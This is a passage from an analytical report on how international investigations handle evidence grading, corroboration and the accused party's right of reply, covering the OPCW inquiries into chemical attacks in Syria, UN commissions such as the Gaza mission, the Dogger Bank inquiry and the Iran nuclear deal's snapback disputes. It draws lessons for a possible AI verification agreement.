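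These definitions are vague. The panel attached no probabilities to the grades, and it is hard to tell "very solid" from "highly convincing". The vagueness didn't matter much in practice, because the panel never used the top two grades for the nine incidents it investigated in 2016. It did add an informal grade, "close to" sufficient. The table combines the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (August 2016) and *Fourth report* (October 2016).

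| Incident | Evidence in August 2016 | Evidence in October 2016 | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | Sufficient | Unchanged | Syrian armed forces |
| Sarmin, 16 March 2015 | Sufficient | Unchanged | Syrian armed forces |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Sufficient | Unchanged | Islamic State |
| Qmenas, 16 March 2015 | Close to sufficient | Sufficient | Syrian armed forces |
| Kafr Zita, 18 April 2014 | Close to sufficient | Unchanged | None |
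| Binnish, 24 March 2015 | Close to sufficient | Unchanged | None |
| Kafr Zita, 11 April 2014 | Insufficient | Unchanged | None |
| Al-Tamanah, 29–30 April 2014 | Insufficient | Unchanged | None |
| Al-Tamanah, 25–26 May 2014 | Insufficient | Unchanged | None |

In Sarmin, a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and released a gas that killed all six people inside. The damage was consistent with an object falling from a great height rather than an explosion. The government told the panel that its forces had not flown that day but supplied no records, and other sources confirmed the helicopter flights that witnesses described. Opposition groups had captured an airbase with 15 helicopters, and the government said nine of them were in working order. The panel looked for evidence that these groups had flown one at the time and found none.

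The panel was more cautious about Kafr Zita on 18 April 2014, although the government admitted bombing the town that day and said that green gas had come out of a house it hit. Someone had moved the remains of the weapon before anyone documented them, so the panel could not tell whether the bomb had contained chlorine or had struck chlorine stored on the ground.

The Qmenas case shows how a grade could change. In August the panel knew that a helicopter had dropped something but not whether it contained chlorine or explosives. By October two witnesses who had been close to the impact had described a strong smell, coughing and irritated eyes. Forensic analysts had confirmed discoloured plants in photographs of the site, satellite images showed a patch of unhealthy vegetation there, and a defence institute had concluded that the crater probably came from an object dropped from high up.

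A year later, in the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), a new panel said it was "confident" that Islamic State had used mustard agent at Umm Hawsh in 2016 and that Syria was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The panel said it was following the 2016 standards, but "confident" was not one of the grades, so readers had to guess whether it was stronger than "sufficient".

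### One threshold: "reasonable grounds"

The Fact-Finding Mission and the identification team use a single threshold for their conclusions, "reasonable grounds", instead of a scale. The identification team defines this as a sufficient and reliable body of information. The threshold is close to the joint mechanism's "sufficient" and well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that many criminal courts require.

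The Fact-Finding Mission does not confirm every allegation. The OPCW (2024) announced that the Mission lacked reasonable grounds to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons in two incidents in Hama governorate in 2017. The reports the Mission had collected contradicted one another and left gaps.

The mission also expressed different degrees of certainty within a single case, the 2018 attack on Douma. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019) reproduces the mission's conclusions. The mission had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine, a category that includes chlorine gas and bleach, and was "likely" chlorine gas. The mission thought it only "possible" that two yellow cylinders at the scene were the source. Separate grades are more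 informative than one grade for the whole case because readers can see which step is doubtful.

A single threshold also hides differences between cases that pass it. Syria refused the identification team entry for its Douma investigation, and the team could not examine either cylinder itself. The team had much better evidence for its latest report, published in January (OPCW, 2026), on a chlorine attack on Kafr Zita on 1 October 2016. The OPCW had kept the cylinder from that attack in storage since April 2017, and Syria's new government supplied official documents. The team reached both conclusions on "reasonable grounds", so the wording does not show that one case had stronger evidence.

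### What corroboration involved

After the Douma attack, the Fact-Finding Mission took samples to the OPCW's laboratory in Rijswijk in the Netherlands, which sent them to outside laboratories, according to Diplomat Magazine (2018). The OPCW approves these laboratories only after they pass its proficiency tests. Two laboratories worked on the mission's samples. The identification team later brought in a third laboratory, a forensic institute and a chemist who had not worked on the case.

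Sending samples to several laboratories protects against a careless or biased chemist but not against planted evidence, because every laboratory would find bleach in concrete that somebody had soaked in bleach. The identification team therefore looked for traces that bleach could not leave. According to its Douma report (OPCW, 2023), bleach and chlorine gas can both add chlorine atoms to phenols, a family of compounds present in concrete, but there is no scientific record of bleach adding a fourth atom, which takes chlorine gas at high concentration. The third laboratory found phenols with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room below one of the cylinders. These phenols also occur as an impurity in an old pesticide, but no laboratory found the pesticide's main ingredient.

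The chain of custody, the record of who held a sample and when, was weak for that piece of concrete. Someone outside the OPCW had collected it the day after the attack, and the team had to reconstruct where it had been until a laboratory received it in July. A sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the concrete if it had been the only such sample, but the mission's own inspectors had taken a pillow cover and flakes of paint from the other site in Douma, and these contained the same compound.

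The chemical evidence still could not rule out every kind of staging, because opposition fighters could have carried real chlorine cylinders into the buildings and opened them. To test this, specialists studied the dents and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. They concluded that the cylinder on one roof must have fallen at least 175 metres, far more than the height of any neighbouring building. The team also gathered statements from 66 witnesses, consulted a toxicologist about the victims' symptoms, and had experts check the time and place of videos.

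Two sources are independent if one could be wrong without the other being wrong for the same reason. The joint mechanism searched for circular reporting, in which several accounts repeat one original. This was a serious risk in Syria, where residents heard about approaching helicopters from local spotters. In some of the 2016 cases, a spotter's description was the only record that a helicopter had delivered the weapon. Most information about craters and munitions came from rescuers, medical staff and foreign-backed monitoring groups, and the panel struggled to find relevant witnesses who did not depend on them.

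The panel also found signs of deception. In some cases people seemed to have brought weapon fragments from elsewhere and placed them at the alleged impact sites. Some videos showed other places or ordinary explosions. In two cases witnesses claimed that looters had robbed houses after a false chemical alert emptied them. These signs were a good reason not to rely on any one kind of evidence, but they did not prove that the attacks were invented, since someone might plant fragments to strengthen a true story.

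The three bodies were not fully independent of one another either. The joint mechanism accepted the Fact-Finding Mission's material "as is", without checking its sources or methods. The identification team also started from the mission's findings, though it reviewed the laboratory data and ordered new tests. The three bodies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if they had investigated independently.

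### The dispute over Douma

In 2019, two former OPCW employees challenged the Fact-Finding Mission's Douma report after its publication. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, they argued that the evidence pointed away from chlorine gas and that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks then released internal emails and an early draft of the report. The OPCW replied that both men had worked only on the early part of the investigation, in minor roles, and had not seen enough of the evidence to dispute the conclusions.

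An OPCW inquiry reported in February 2020 that the two men had broken confidentiality rules. Whether they were right about the cylinders was a separate question. Russia and Syria had proposed a closed meeting with the mission's team, but the OPCW's staff declined. Syria's ambassador complained about this at a meeting in January 2020 and accused the mission of deliberately manipulating evidence, according to a United Nations summary (2020). The OPCW may have feared that the closed meeting would become an interrogation of its inspectors. However, its refusal and the focus on leaks made it easier to argue that it was avoiding the scientific questions.

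The identification team answered many of those questions in January 2023. It concluded that chlorine from the cylinder on the roof had killed 43 people. Several features of the scene had looked suspicious to critics:

- **The speed of the deaths.** Chlorine often gives people time to escape. Two separately developed models of how the gas spread indicated that it reached very high concentrations quickly, and some victims had probably climbed towards it from the basement because people in the area had learned to seek higher ground in a chemical attack.
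- **The cylinder on the bed.** At the second site a cylinder broke through a roof and came to rest on a bed, with its valve intact. The team's simulations suggested that it had landed almost flat after a fall of at least 140 metres, which fitted its being pushed out of the back of a helicopter.
- **The helicopter's height.** Russia objected that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire, but this cylinder must have fallen from below about 1,000 metres. Pilots and military analysts told the team that a lower flight was plausible, particularly after dark.

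Much of the evidence in the 2023 report was new. For example, the Fact-Finding Mission had collected a copper wire from below the roof but never had it analysed. The identification team sent it to a forensic laboratory, and the corrosion matched exposure to chlorine gas rather than ordinary weathering or salt. Robinson's *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* overlooks this new evidence when it argues that the report's conclusion is untenable because the report incorporates the anomalies raised by former employees without resolving them.

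The chemical evidence that the cylinders had released chlorine was stronger than the evidence about who had dropped them, but the team applied the same standard, "reasonable grounds", to both findings. Syria and Russia both flew the same type of helicopter in the area. The team relied partly on unnamed sources to link the aircraft to a Syrian unit, and it had no conclusive information pointing to another air force.

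Russia and Syria did little to test their own explanation. The team asked Syria for evidence in December 2021 and got no reply. It asked Russia a month later, and Russia supplied nothing, answering that the OPCW had exceeded its powers in creating the team. Syria had earlier promised to keep the cylinders safe for its own investigation. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air strike in June had destroyed them, and it never shared the results of its investigation.

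### How a veto ended the joint mechanism

The Security Council created the joint mechanism for one year and renewed it for another in 2016, so its mandate was due to expire in November 2017. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the panel delivered its report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia and Syria then accused the panel of bias, according to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics. Russia vetoed two more drafts in mid-November, the last of which would have extended the investigation by only 30 days.

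Russia could end the investigation by vetoing its renewal because the mandate had an expiry date. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and the agreement of the other permanent members. A short mandate also gives a panel's staff a reason to avoid blaming a powerful state's ally, since they may lose their jobs if they do.

The identification team is harder to shut down because no OPCW member has a veto, so its opponents have attacked its legality and funding instead. Jakob reports in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that Russia and Iran refused to support the OPCW's 2022–23 budget partly because it paid for the team, which they considered illegal. The budget passed by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. The team still cannot compel anyone to give it evidence, and Syria kept it out until the government fell.

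### Did the grades narrow the disagreement?

Neither the Syrian government nor Russia accepted blame in response to the graded findings. In 2016 Syria called the Fact-Finding Mission's reports "unprofessional and politicised" in a 17-page critique, according to Al-Bab. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the state news agency TASS that the evidence against Syria was not "convincing enough" and came entirely from the opposition and its sympathisers. He was wrong that all of it came from them, because the panel had also used forensic analysis, satellite images and information from governments, but he could cite the panel's admission that independent witnesses were hard to find.

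Syria's critique also inadvertently contradicted the government's earlier statement to the panel that no flight plans existed for the periods under investigation. It mentioned that a Syrian committee had reviewed the flight plans. The panel asked which military units or other bodies had supplied them, but had received no reply when it published its October report.

The investigations narrowed the argument about the facts. In May 2019 Russia told the UN that it did not contest the finding that the Douma cylinders may have contained chlorine, and Syria itself later called them "chlorine cylinders". After that, the main question was how the cylinders had got there. The mission probably helped by stating its conclusion about the chemical separately, since Russia could accept that conclusion without accepting that Syria was guilty.

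The motives of governments with less at stake are harder to judge. In 2023 the OPCW's members urged restrictions on exports that could help Syria make chemical weapons. FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), a memo from a Washington think tank hostile to Russia, reports a vote of 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions and another 69 members absent or not voting. Few governments defended Syria, but most members did not vote against it either. Those that abstained or did not vote may have doubted the evidence, disliked the trade measures or wanted to stay out of a quarrel between great powers.

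The panel blamed Syria for three of the eight chlorine attacks and Islamic State for the mustard attack, and left the other five chlorine cases open. Russia could quote the panel's cautious wording, but bolder wording would have been riskier. If the panel had blamed Syria for all eight, the misplaced fragments and mislabelled videos could have discredited the well-supported findings along with the weak ones.

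Syria's position changed only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government promised investigators full access, and in September 2025 it gave the identification team documents about the 2016 attack on Kafr Zita. The new government had a reason to want Assad blamed, so the team still had to check whether somebody had planted the cylinder or faked the injuries. Chemists examined the cylinder's paint, brass valve and internal corrosion, and the team again concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped it.

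## UN commissions of inquiry: the accused party's right of reply

A commission of inquiry is a temporary panel, usually of three or five people, that a UN body or official sets up to investigate serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. It collects evidence, decides what happened and recommends what governments should do, but it is not a court and cannot punish anyone. By 2015 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) had supported or sent close to 50 of these panels and similar missions, according to its handbook, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions on International Human Rights* (2015).

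Russia and Syria complained that the OPCW would not discuss its evidence on Douma with them, and states facing UN commissions often make similar complaints. A right of reply gives an accused state a reason to take part and the panel a chance to catch its mistakes, but the UN's rules on it are loose.

### What the rules promise

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991), which covers missions to protect international peace, contains the broadest promise of a right of reply. The states directly concerned should be able to give their views on the facts "at all stages". If the UN publishes the results, it should also publish the views of any of these states that want this. However, the declaration is not binding, and it names only the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General as able to send missions. The Human Rights Council,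 which sets up many of today's commissions, was created in 2006.

The UN human rights office lists the declaration among its standards, but the office's 23 model rules of procedure give an accused state no right to see a draft report or comment on it. In practice, commissions have often sent the state a copy of the report a few days before release, which is enough time to prepare a press statement but not to get a finding changed. A few have sent a draft and asked for comments by a deadline. Others have sent nothing, especially when the state refused to cooperate.

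Lawyers have also written guidelines for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which do much of the world's human rights fact-finding. The table compares the two UN documents with the 2009 *Guidelines on International Human Rights Fact-Finding Visits and Reports* from the International Bar Association and the Raoul Wallenberg Institute.

| Protection | 1991 declaration | UN human rights office | Guidelines for NGOs |
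|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mandate | Clear mandate; impartial fact-finding | Mandate must not prejudge anything | No predetermined conclusions |
| Impartial members | Members take no instructions from governments | Candidates disclose past statements, politics and financial interests | Members with a conflict of interest step aside |
| Notice of adverse findings | States can comment on the facts at all stages | Optional | Optional |
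| Time to answer | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Publication of the reply | Yes, if the state wishes | Commission decides how to include it | Yes, if the government consents |

None of the three clearly requires a commission to show the accused its draft findings. A state could answer general questions for months and still first learn of a damaging finding from the news.

Even a published reply may reach few readers. UN reports usually have a limit of 10,700 words, so commissions put extra material in annexes, sometimes including the accused state's letters. The UN usually translates only the main report, so a diplomat who relies on the Arabic or Chinese version may be unable to read the state's reply to the accusations in it.

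### The Gaza mission's mandate and members

On 12 January 2009, during a three-week war in Gaza, the Human Rights Council voted to investigate violations by Israel. The resolution did not ask for an investigation of the Palestinian armed groups firing rockets at Israeli towns. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, declined to lead the mission because she thought the mandate was one-sided.

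Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, took the job on different terms. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *HPCR Advanced Practitioner's Handbook on Commissions of Inquiry* (2015) recounts that he and the Council's president agreed on a new mandate covering "all violations" connected with the war. This was an improvement, and the mission investigated both sides. But the Council never voted on the new wording, so Israel could still cite the original resolution as evidence of bias.

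Other commissions have interpreted one-sided mandates more timidly or more inventively. A 2006 commission on Lebanon decided that it had no authority to investigate Hezbollah's attacks on Israel, and considered the group's conduct only where it helped in judging Israel's. A mission to the Gazan town of Beit Hanoun also had a mandate that mentioned only Israel, but it assessed Hamas too, relying on a line elsewhere in the same resolution that urged "all concerned parties" to obey the laws of war.

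The dates a mandate covers can also favour one side. In 1997 the UN planned to investigate killings in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1996 onwards. The government objected that this would leave out earlier ethnic violence and raids by Rwandan militias, and the Secretary-General moved the start date back to March 1993. The government later obstructed the investigators, but its objection was fair. An AI agreement should let an accused state raise such points before an investigation starts. For example, if a panel examined only the months after one country opened a large data centre, it might miss an identical breach by its rival a year earlier.

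Goldstone's mission had a second problem that changing the mandate could not solve. One of its four members, the British law professor Christine Chinkin, had signed a letter to the Sunday Times, published in January 2009 under a headline calling Israel's bombardment of Gaza a war crime. The letter also condemned Hamas's rockets as war crimes. UN Watch, a Geneva group that often defends Israel, asked for her removal. The mission kept her, arguing that it was not a court and that the letter mainly concerned whether Israel had a right to go to war, which the mission was not judging. Goldstone later acknowledged that the letter would have been grounds for disqualifying her from a judicial inquiry.

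The mission's distinction was legally sound, but I doubt many Israelis found it reassuring.

The human rights office's handbook, published six years later, warns that past public statements can make a candidate appear biased. It still offers no procedure for challenging a member after appointment.

### Israel's refusal and the mission's findings

Israel refused to take part because it saw the mission as inherently biased, according to ECF's *Goldstone Report*, a summary by an Israeli think tank. The mission had to enter Gaza through Egypt. It could not visit the Israeli towns hit by rockets, so it heard witnesses from Israel in Geneva.

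Before completing its findings, the mission sent long lists of questions to Israel, the Palestinian Authority and the authorities in Gaza, according to the report's executive summary. Both Palestinian administrations replied, but Israel did not. The mission could still get part of Israel's account from a report that the Israeli government had published that July.

The evidence from Gaza had gaps too, even though the authorities there cooperated. People were reluctant to talk about the armed groups. The mission found no evidence that these groups had forced civilians to stay near the fighting, but if this had happened, witnesses who feared Hamas might not have told foreign investigators about it.

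The mission accused both sides of serious crimes. It found that rockets and mortars had terrorised Israeli civilians and killed four people and injured hundreds during the war. Its gravest charge against Israel, made in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the United Nations Fact Finding Mission on the Gaza Conflict* (2009), was that the country had carried out a "deliberately disproportionate attack designed to punish, humiliate and terrorize a civilian population".

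The mission inferred that the destruction was deliberate partly from Israeli officials' own descriptions of careful preparation, legal advice and almost no mistakes. It also relied on soldiers' accounts and public statements by Israeli leaders. But it had investigated only 36 incidents, and it could not question the officials who had planned the operation. A reply from Israel would have been most useful on the question of intent, because craters and medical records are much better evidence of what happened than of why it happened.

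### Goldstone's reconsideration

In April 2011, about a year and a half after the report came out, Goldstone wrote in the Washington Post that new information indicated Israel had not intentionally targeted civilians "as a matter of policy". His main example was an attack that killed some 29 members of the al-Samouni family. He wrote that a commander had apparently misread a drone image. He regretted that Israel had not given its evidence to the mission.

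The other three members replied in the Guardian two weeks later. They rejected any suggestion that later events had made part of the report "unsubstantiated, erroneous or inaccurate", as the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative quotes them. They also pointed out that a UN committee had found no sign that Israel was investigating the people who designed and ordered the operation.

Goldstone's new evidence was good reason to doubt that the al-Samouni attack was deliberate. It was weaker evidence about Israeli policy, because one mistaken strike could have happened whether or not Israel had a policy of targeting civilians. His colleagues were right about that, but the original finding about policy had also relied on inference from a limited set of incidents. Israeli cooperation in 2009 might not have prevented the dispute, since Israel was still investigating many of the incidents.

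Nobody had the authority to settle the matter, because the mission had ceased to exist when it delivered its report and its former members could speak only for themselves. Israel wanted the UN to retract the report, but the UN did not do so. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by letting a panel reopen a finding when important new evidence appears, such as training logs that a developer had withheld.

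### Dogger Bank: an inquiry that both sides accepted

Britain and Russia had handled a dangerous accusation much better a century earlier. On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, sinking one and killing two fishermen. Many people in Britain wanted war, while the Russian admiral, Zinovy Rozhestvensky, insisted that Japanese torpedo boats had been among the trawlers.

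Within five weeks the two governments agreed to an inquiry by five admirals. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied one, and those four chose the fifth, from Austria-Hungary. Britain and Russia each had an agent to present its case. The inquiry sat in Paris and reported on 26 February 1905, about four months after the shooting.

The admirals found that there had been no torpedo boats, and most of them concluded that the Russians had not been justified in opening fire. The report recorded the Russian member's dissent and stated that the findings did not discredit Rozhestvensky's military ability or his humanity. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation, and the crisis ended.

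The procedure was only part of the reason the inquiry into Russia's conduct succeeded. Russia was already losing one war and badly wanted to avoid another. It admitted firing the shots, so the dispute was about a single night and whether an honest mistake was excusable. Israel, by contrast, faced accusations of war crimes from a Council it considered hostile, and it had not agreed to the mandate or the members.

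Still, the United States and China could copy the way the admirals were chosen. Each would appoint experts to a panel, and those experts would choose a neutral chair. Majority voting would matter as much as the appointments, because the Russian admiral could have blocked the main finding if the inquiry had required consensus.

### Delay, exposed witnesses and hidden evidence

Giving the accused time to answer can take up much of an investigation. The 2011 commission on Côte d'Ivoire had about six weeks to investigate and write its report, so two weeks for comments would have taken a third of that. A fixed deadline limits the delay, provided the commission can publish without a reply once the deadline passes. Investigators can also send the accused each allegation as soon as they have enough evidence for it, instead of waiting for a full draft.

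The danger to witnesses is harder to deal with. Muhammad Srour, a Palestinian, testified at the Gaza mission's public hearings in Geneva in July 2009, and Israeli forces detained him on his way home to the West Bank. Israel told the mission that the arrest had nothing to do with his testimony and later released him on bail. The Harvard handbook advises against public hearings, partly because of such risks, and recommends leaving names and other identifying details out of reports.

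But redaction makes it harder to reply. Suppose an engineer reports a secret training run, and only six people had access to the records she describes. If the panel gives the developer the date and the cluster, the developer may work out who she is. If it redacts them, an innocent developer cannot show that the cluster was switched off that day. British courts sometimes handle a similar problem by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who can see secret evidence and challenge it for the accused but generally cannot discuss it with them. An AI panel could do the same, although the advocate would need technical help to know which questions to ask.

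A guilty state can use the warning to hide evidence, but investigators who have already copied that evidence lose little by describing the allegation. A panel should therefore secure the records before it asks for a reply. For AI, this could mean copying the logs of every recent training run, so that the developer does not learn which one the panel suspects. Copying the logs would not protect evidence that the panel does not know exists.

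### When the accused will not answer

When a state does not cooperate, the commission usually records that fact. OHCHR expects each final report to describe how much the state cooperated and how any refusal affected the work. The International Bar Association and Raoul Wallenberg Institute likewise advise NGOs to note when a government does not respond to a request for comments. This stops a state from claiming that nobody asked for its side, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

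When an accused state refuses to cooperate, a commission can lower its stated confidence on questions that only that state could answer, much as the investigators on Syria graded their evidence. Presuming guilt from the refusal, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation, would punish a state that had good reason to distrust the commission. The commission should also send the state its draft report, since this takes little effort and the state may still correct an error.

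In January 2026 the Human Rights Council extended its fact-finding mission on Iran and asked it to investigate the crackdown on protests that had begun in December 2025. Iran, which had kept the mission out of the country since its creation in 2022, rejected the decision as illegitimate.

Israel has also refused to cooperate with a commission the Council created in 2021, even though the commission's mandate covers violations in both Israel and the Palestinian territories. Israel objected to its lack of an end date and to its members. One member, Miloon Kothari, said in 2022 that a "Jewish lobby" largely controlled social media. He apologised and kept his seat. In September 2025 the commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. As in 2009, the panel had to judge Israel's intent without a reply from Israel, and it inferred that intent from leaders' statements and the pattern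 of the military's conduct. Israel rejected the report and called for the commission's abolition.

Syria's new government gave a UN commission access to the coastal areas where about 1,400 people, mostly civilians from the Alawite minority, had been killed in March 2025. The commission reported that August that government forces and fighters alongside them had probably committed war crimes, as had supporters of the former government. But it found no evidence that the government had planned the attacks. The foreign minister replied in a letter that his government took the allegations seriously and would use the recommendations as a guide. Because the government had let the investigators in, the finding about its policy was much harder to dismiss as guesswork.

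## The Iran nuclear deal: the snapback disputes of 2020 and 2025

UN commissions of inquiry can only recommend punishment, but under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, one government could bring back UN sanctions on Iran with a complaint that no other government could veto. Diplomats call this process snapback. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly every other member of the Security Council replied that it no longer had the right. France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried in 2025 and succeeded, at least formally, but Iran, Russia and China still maintain that the sanctions never returned.

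### What the deal exchanged

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. A power plant can run on uranium at that level, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. The IAEA would check compliance, and the other participants would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

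If Western governments agreed to sanctions relief and Iran later cheated, Russia or China could veto any new UN sanctions. The negotiators' solution to this problem is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which endorsed the deal six days after it was reached and attached its full text.

### From complaint to sanctions in 65 days

A participant with a complaint was supposed to take it first to the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants. If that failed, the participant could take several further steps.

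| Who considers the complaint | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days, or longer if all participants agree |
| Foreign ministers | 15 days, or longer if all participants agree |
| Advisory Board, alongside the ministers or instead of them | 15 days to give a non-binding opinion |
| Joint Commission again, to consider the Board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| UN Security Council | 30 days from the accuser's notice |

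Without extensions, the steps before the Council take at most 35 days, so the whole process takes up to 65. Although that is quick for diplomacy, AI development can move faster. In the earlier Colossus example, a single training run crossed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 27 days.

The Advisory Board is the only independent element. Each side in the dispute appoints one of its three members, and the third is independent. Either side can ask for a Board, but neither has to accept its opinion.

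The accuser then decides for itself whether the others have resolved its complaint. If it is dissatisfied and considers the problem "significant non-performance", it can stop meeting its commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. Neither the deal nor the resolution defines that term. The notice should describe the accuser's good-faith efforts to use the earlier steps, but nobody has to certify that those efforts were adequate or that the charge is true.

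### How the veto worked in reverse

Once the Council receives a valid notice, it votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief rather than whether to impose sanctions. Any member can submit the draft resolution. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must. Unless the Council adopts the draft within 30 days of the notice, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again.

Like any substantive resolution, the draft needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. An accuser with a permanent seat can therefore veto the relief and restore the sanctions, even if the other 14 members disagree. Germany has no veto, so it would need a permanent member to veto the draft or at least seven members not to vote for it. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests also require one side to find the votes, but those votes only decide whether inspectors visit, whereas this one decides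 whether sanctions return.

The accuser can stop the process within the 30 days by telling the Council that the problem is resolved. The returning sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed while the relief was in force, provided the contracts were consistent with the deal and the UN resolutions. This protects some third parties from a false accusation, but a company would still hesitate to sign a ten-year contract if one government could close the market in a month.

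Any participant state, including Iran, could file a notice under this mechanism, but the consequence was always the return of UN sanctions on Iran. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and then reduce its own compliance. Iran warned during the negotiations that it would do this if sanctions returned, and the deal's text records the warning.

Unless snapback happened first, the arrangement would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and the Council would then drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

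### 2020: can a state that left the deal still accuse?

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. On 14 August 2020 the UN Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran that would otherwise end in October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Snapback would keep the embargo in place without a vote that the United States could lose.

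Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent a notice of significant non-performance, which Craft forwarded to the Council (*Letter dated 20 August 2020*, 2020). Pompeo cited a June IAEA report showing that Iran had enriched uranium beyond 3.67%, stored more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and enriched uranium at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal forbade it. He had good evidence that Iran had exceeded the limits, although the timing suggests that he also had a political motive.

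The dispute was about standing, the right to bring the charge. In a legal memo that the UN Security Council (2020) circulated, the United States pointed out that Resolution 2231 lists it by name among the "JCPOA participants". It argued that the right to start snapback came from the resolution, whereas the commitments it had abandoned were non-binding political promises in the deal. FDD (2020), which supported this reading, added that the resolution had no provision for changing the list in response to a state's later behaviour.

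Four elected Council members, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Tunisia, made the opposing argument in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 August 2020* (2020). They argued that a state that had left the deal could not act as a participant under the resolution, because the two were "inextricably linked". Borrell (2020), the coordinator of the Joint Commission, took the same position in *Statement by E.U. High Representative Josep Borrell*. Russia cited a broader principle from a 1971 International Court of Justice opinion, that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that came with them.

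The American reading fits the wording of the list, and the drafters had left room for it. As the Congressional Research Service noted, the deal has no withdrawal clause, and the resolution does not address a government that stops performing its commitments. But the reading would let a state break the deal, wait for the other side to respond, and then use the deal to punish that response. The United States had also described its 2018 decision as ending its "participation".

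Thirteen of the 15 Council members, all but the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to oppose the move, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, said it was not in a position to take further action because members had no consensus, as Reuters' *UN council president says no further action on US sanctions move* (2020) reported. Niger took over the presidency in September and did not put a draft to a vote either.

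The United States argued that the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief, so the lack of a vote made no difference. It announced their return in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 September 2020* (2020). France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) had already replied in their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (2020) that the notice was "incapable of having legal effect".

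ASIL Insights (2020), a publication of the American Society of International Law, found that other governments broadly ignored the American claim. The UN Secretary-General left the question to the Security Council, and the UN did not revive the sanctions machinery. Governments had stopped snapback without vetoing it or voting it down, by refusing to accept that the United States could start it. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

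### 2025: the evidence against Iran

By 2025 Iran's breaches were much larger. The E3's ministers notified the Council on 28 August, through Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. They relied mostly on figures from successive IAEA reports:

- In November 2019 Iran had 372.3 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, about a quarter over the limit. By the report of 31 May 2025 it had 8,413.3 kg, at least 28 times the limit.
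- The 2025 stock included 408.6 kg enriched to 60%. The IAEA counts material in "significant quantities", each being roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb from it, and this was more than nine of them. No other country without nuclear weapons was producing uranium at that level.
- Iran had resumed enrichment at Fordow and run advanced centrifuges beyond the agreed limits.
- It had stopped the extra inspections that the deal required, and the IAEA had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges even before the war of June 2025.

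Because of the last problem, the IAEA could not assure other governments that the programme was peaceful. This is a weaker conclusion than a finding that Iran was building a bomb. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors had also formally found, on 12 June 2025, that Iran was violating its Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement, which is separate from the JCPOA. The vote was 19 to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed, 11 countries abstaining and two not voting. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Much of that activity dated from the early 2000s or before.

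The Board's finding therefore concerned a different agreement from the one the E3 accused Iran of breaking, and the E3 did not cite it in their notice. It still mattered politically, because an authorised body had found against Iran after years of inspectors' reports. Iran called the vote political. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for the attack. Israel's planning clearly predated the vote, so the finding can hardly have caused the attack. But an accused state may become less willing to admit inspectors if it thinks their work helps somebody choose targets.

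### The objections of Iran, Russia and China

The three governments argued in the Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Joint letter by the foreign ministers of Iran China and Russia* (2025) that the E3 had no right to complain and had skipped part of the procedure. They largely avoided arguing about the uranium figures.

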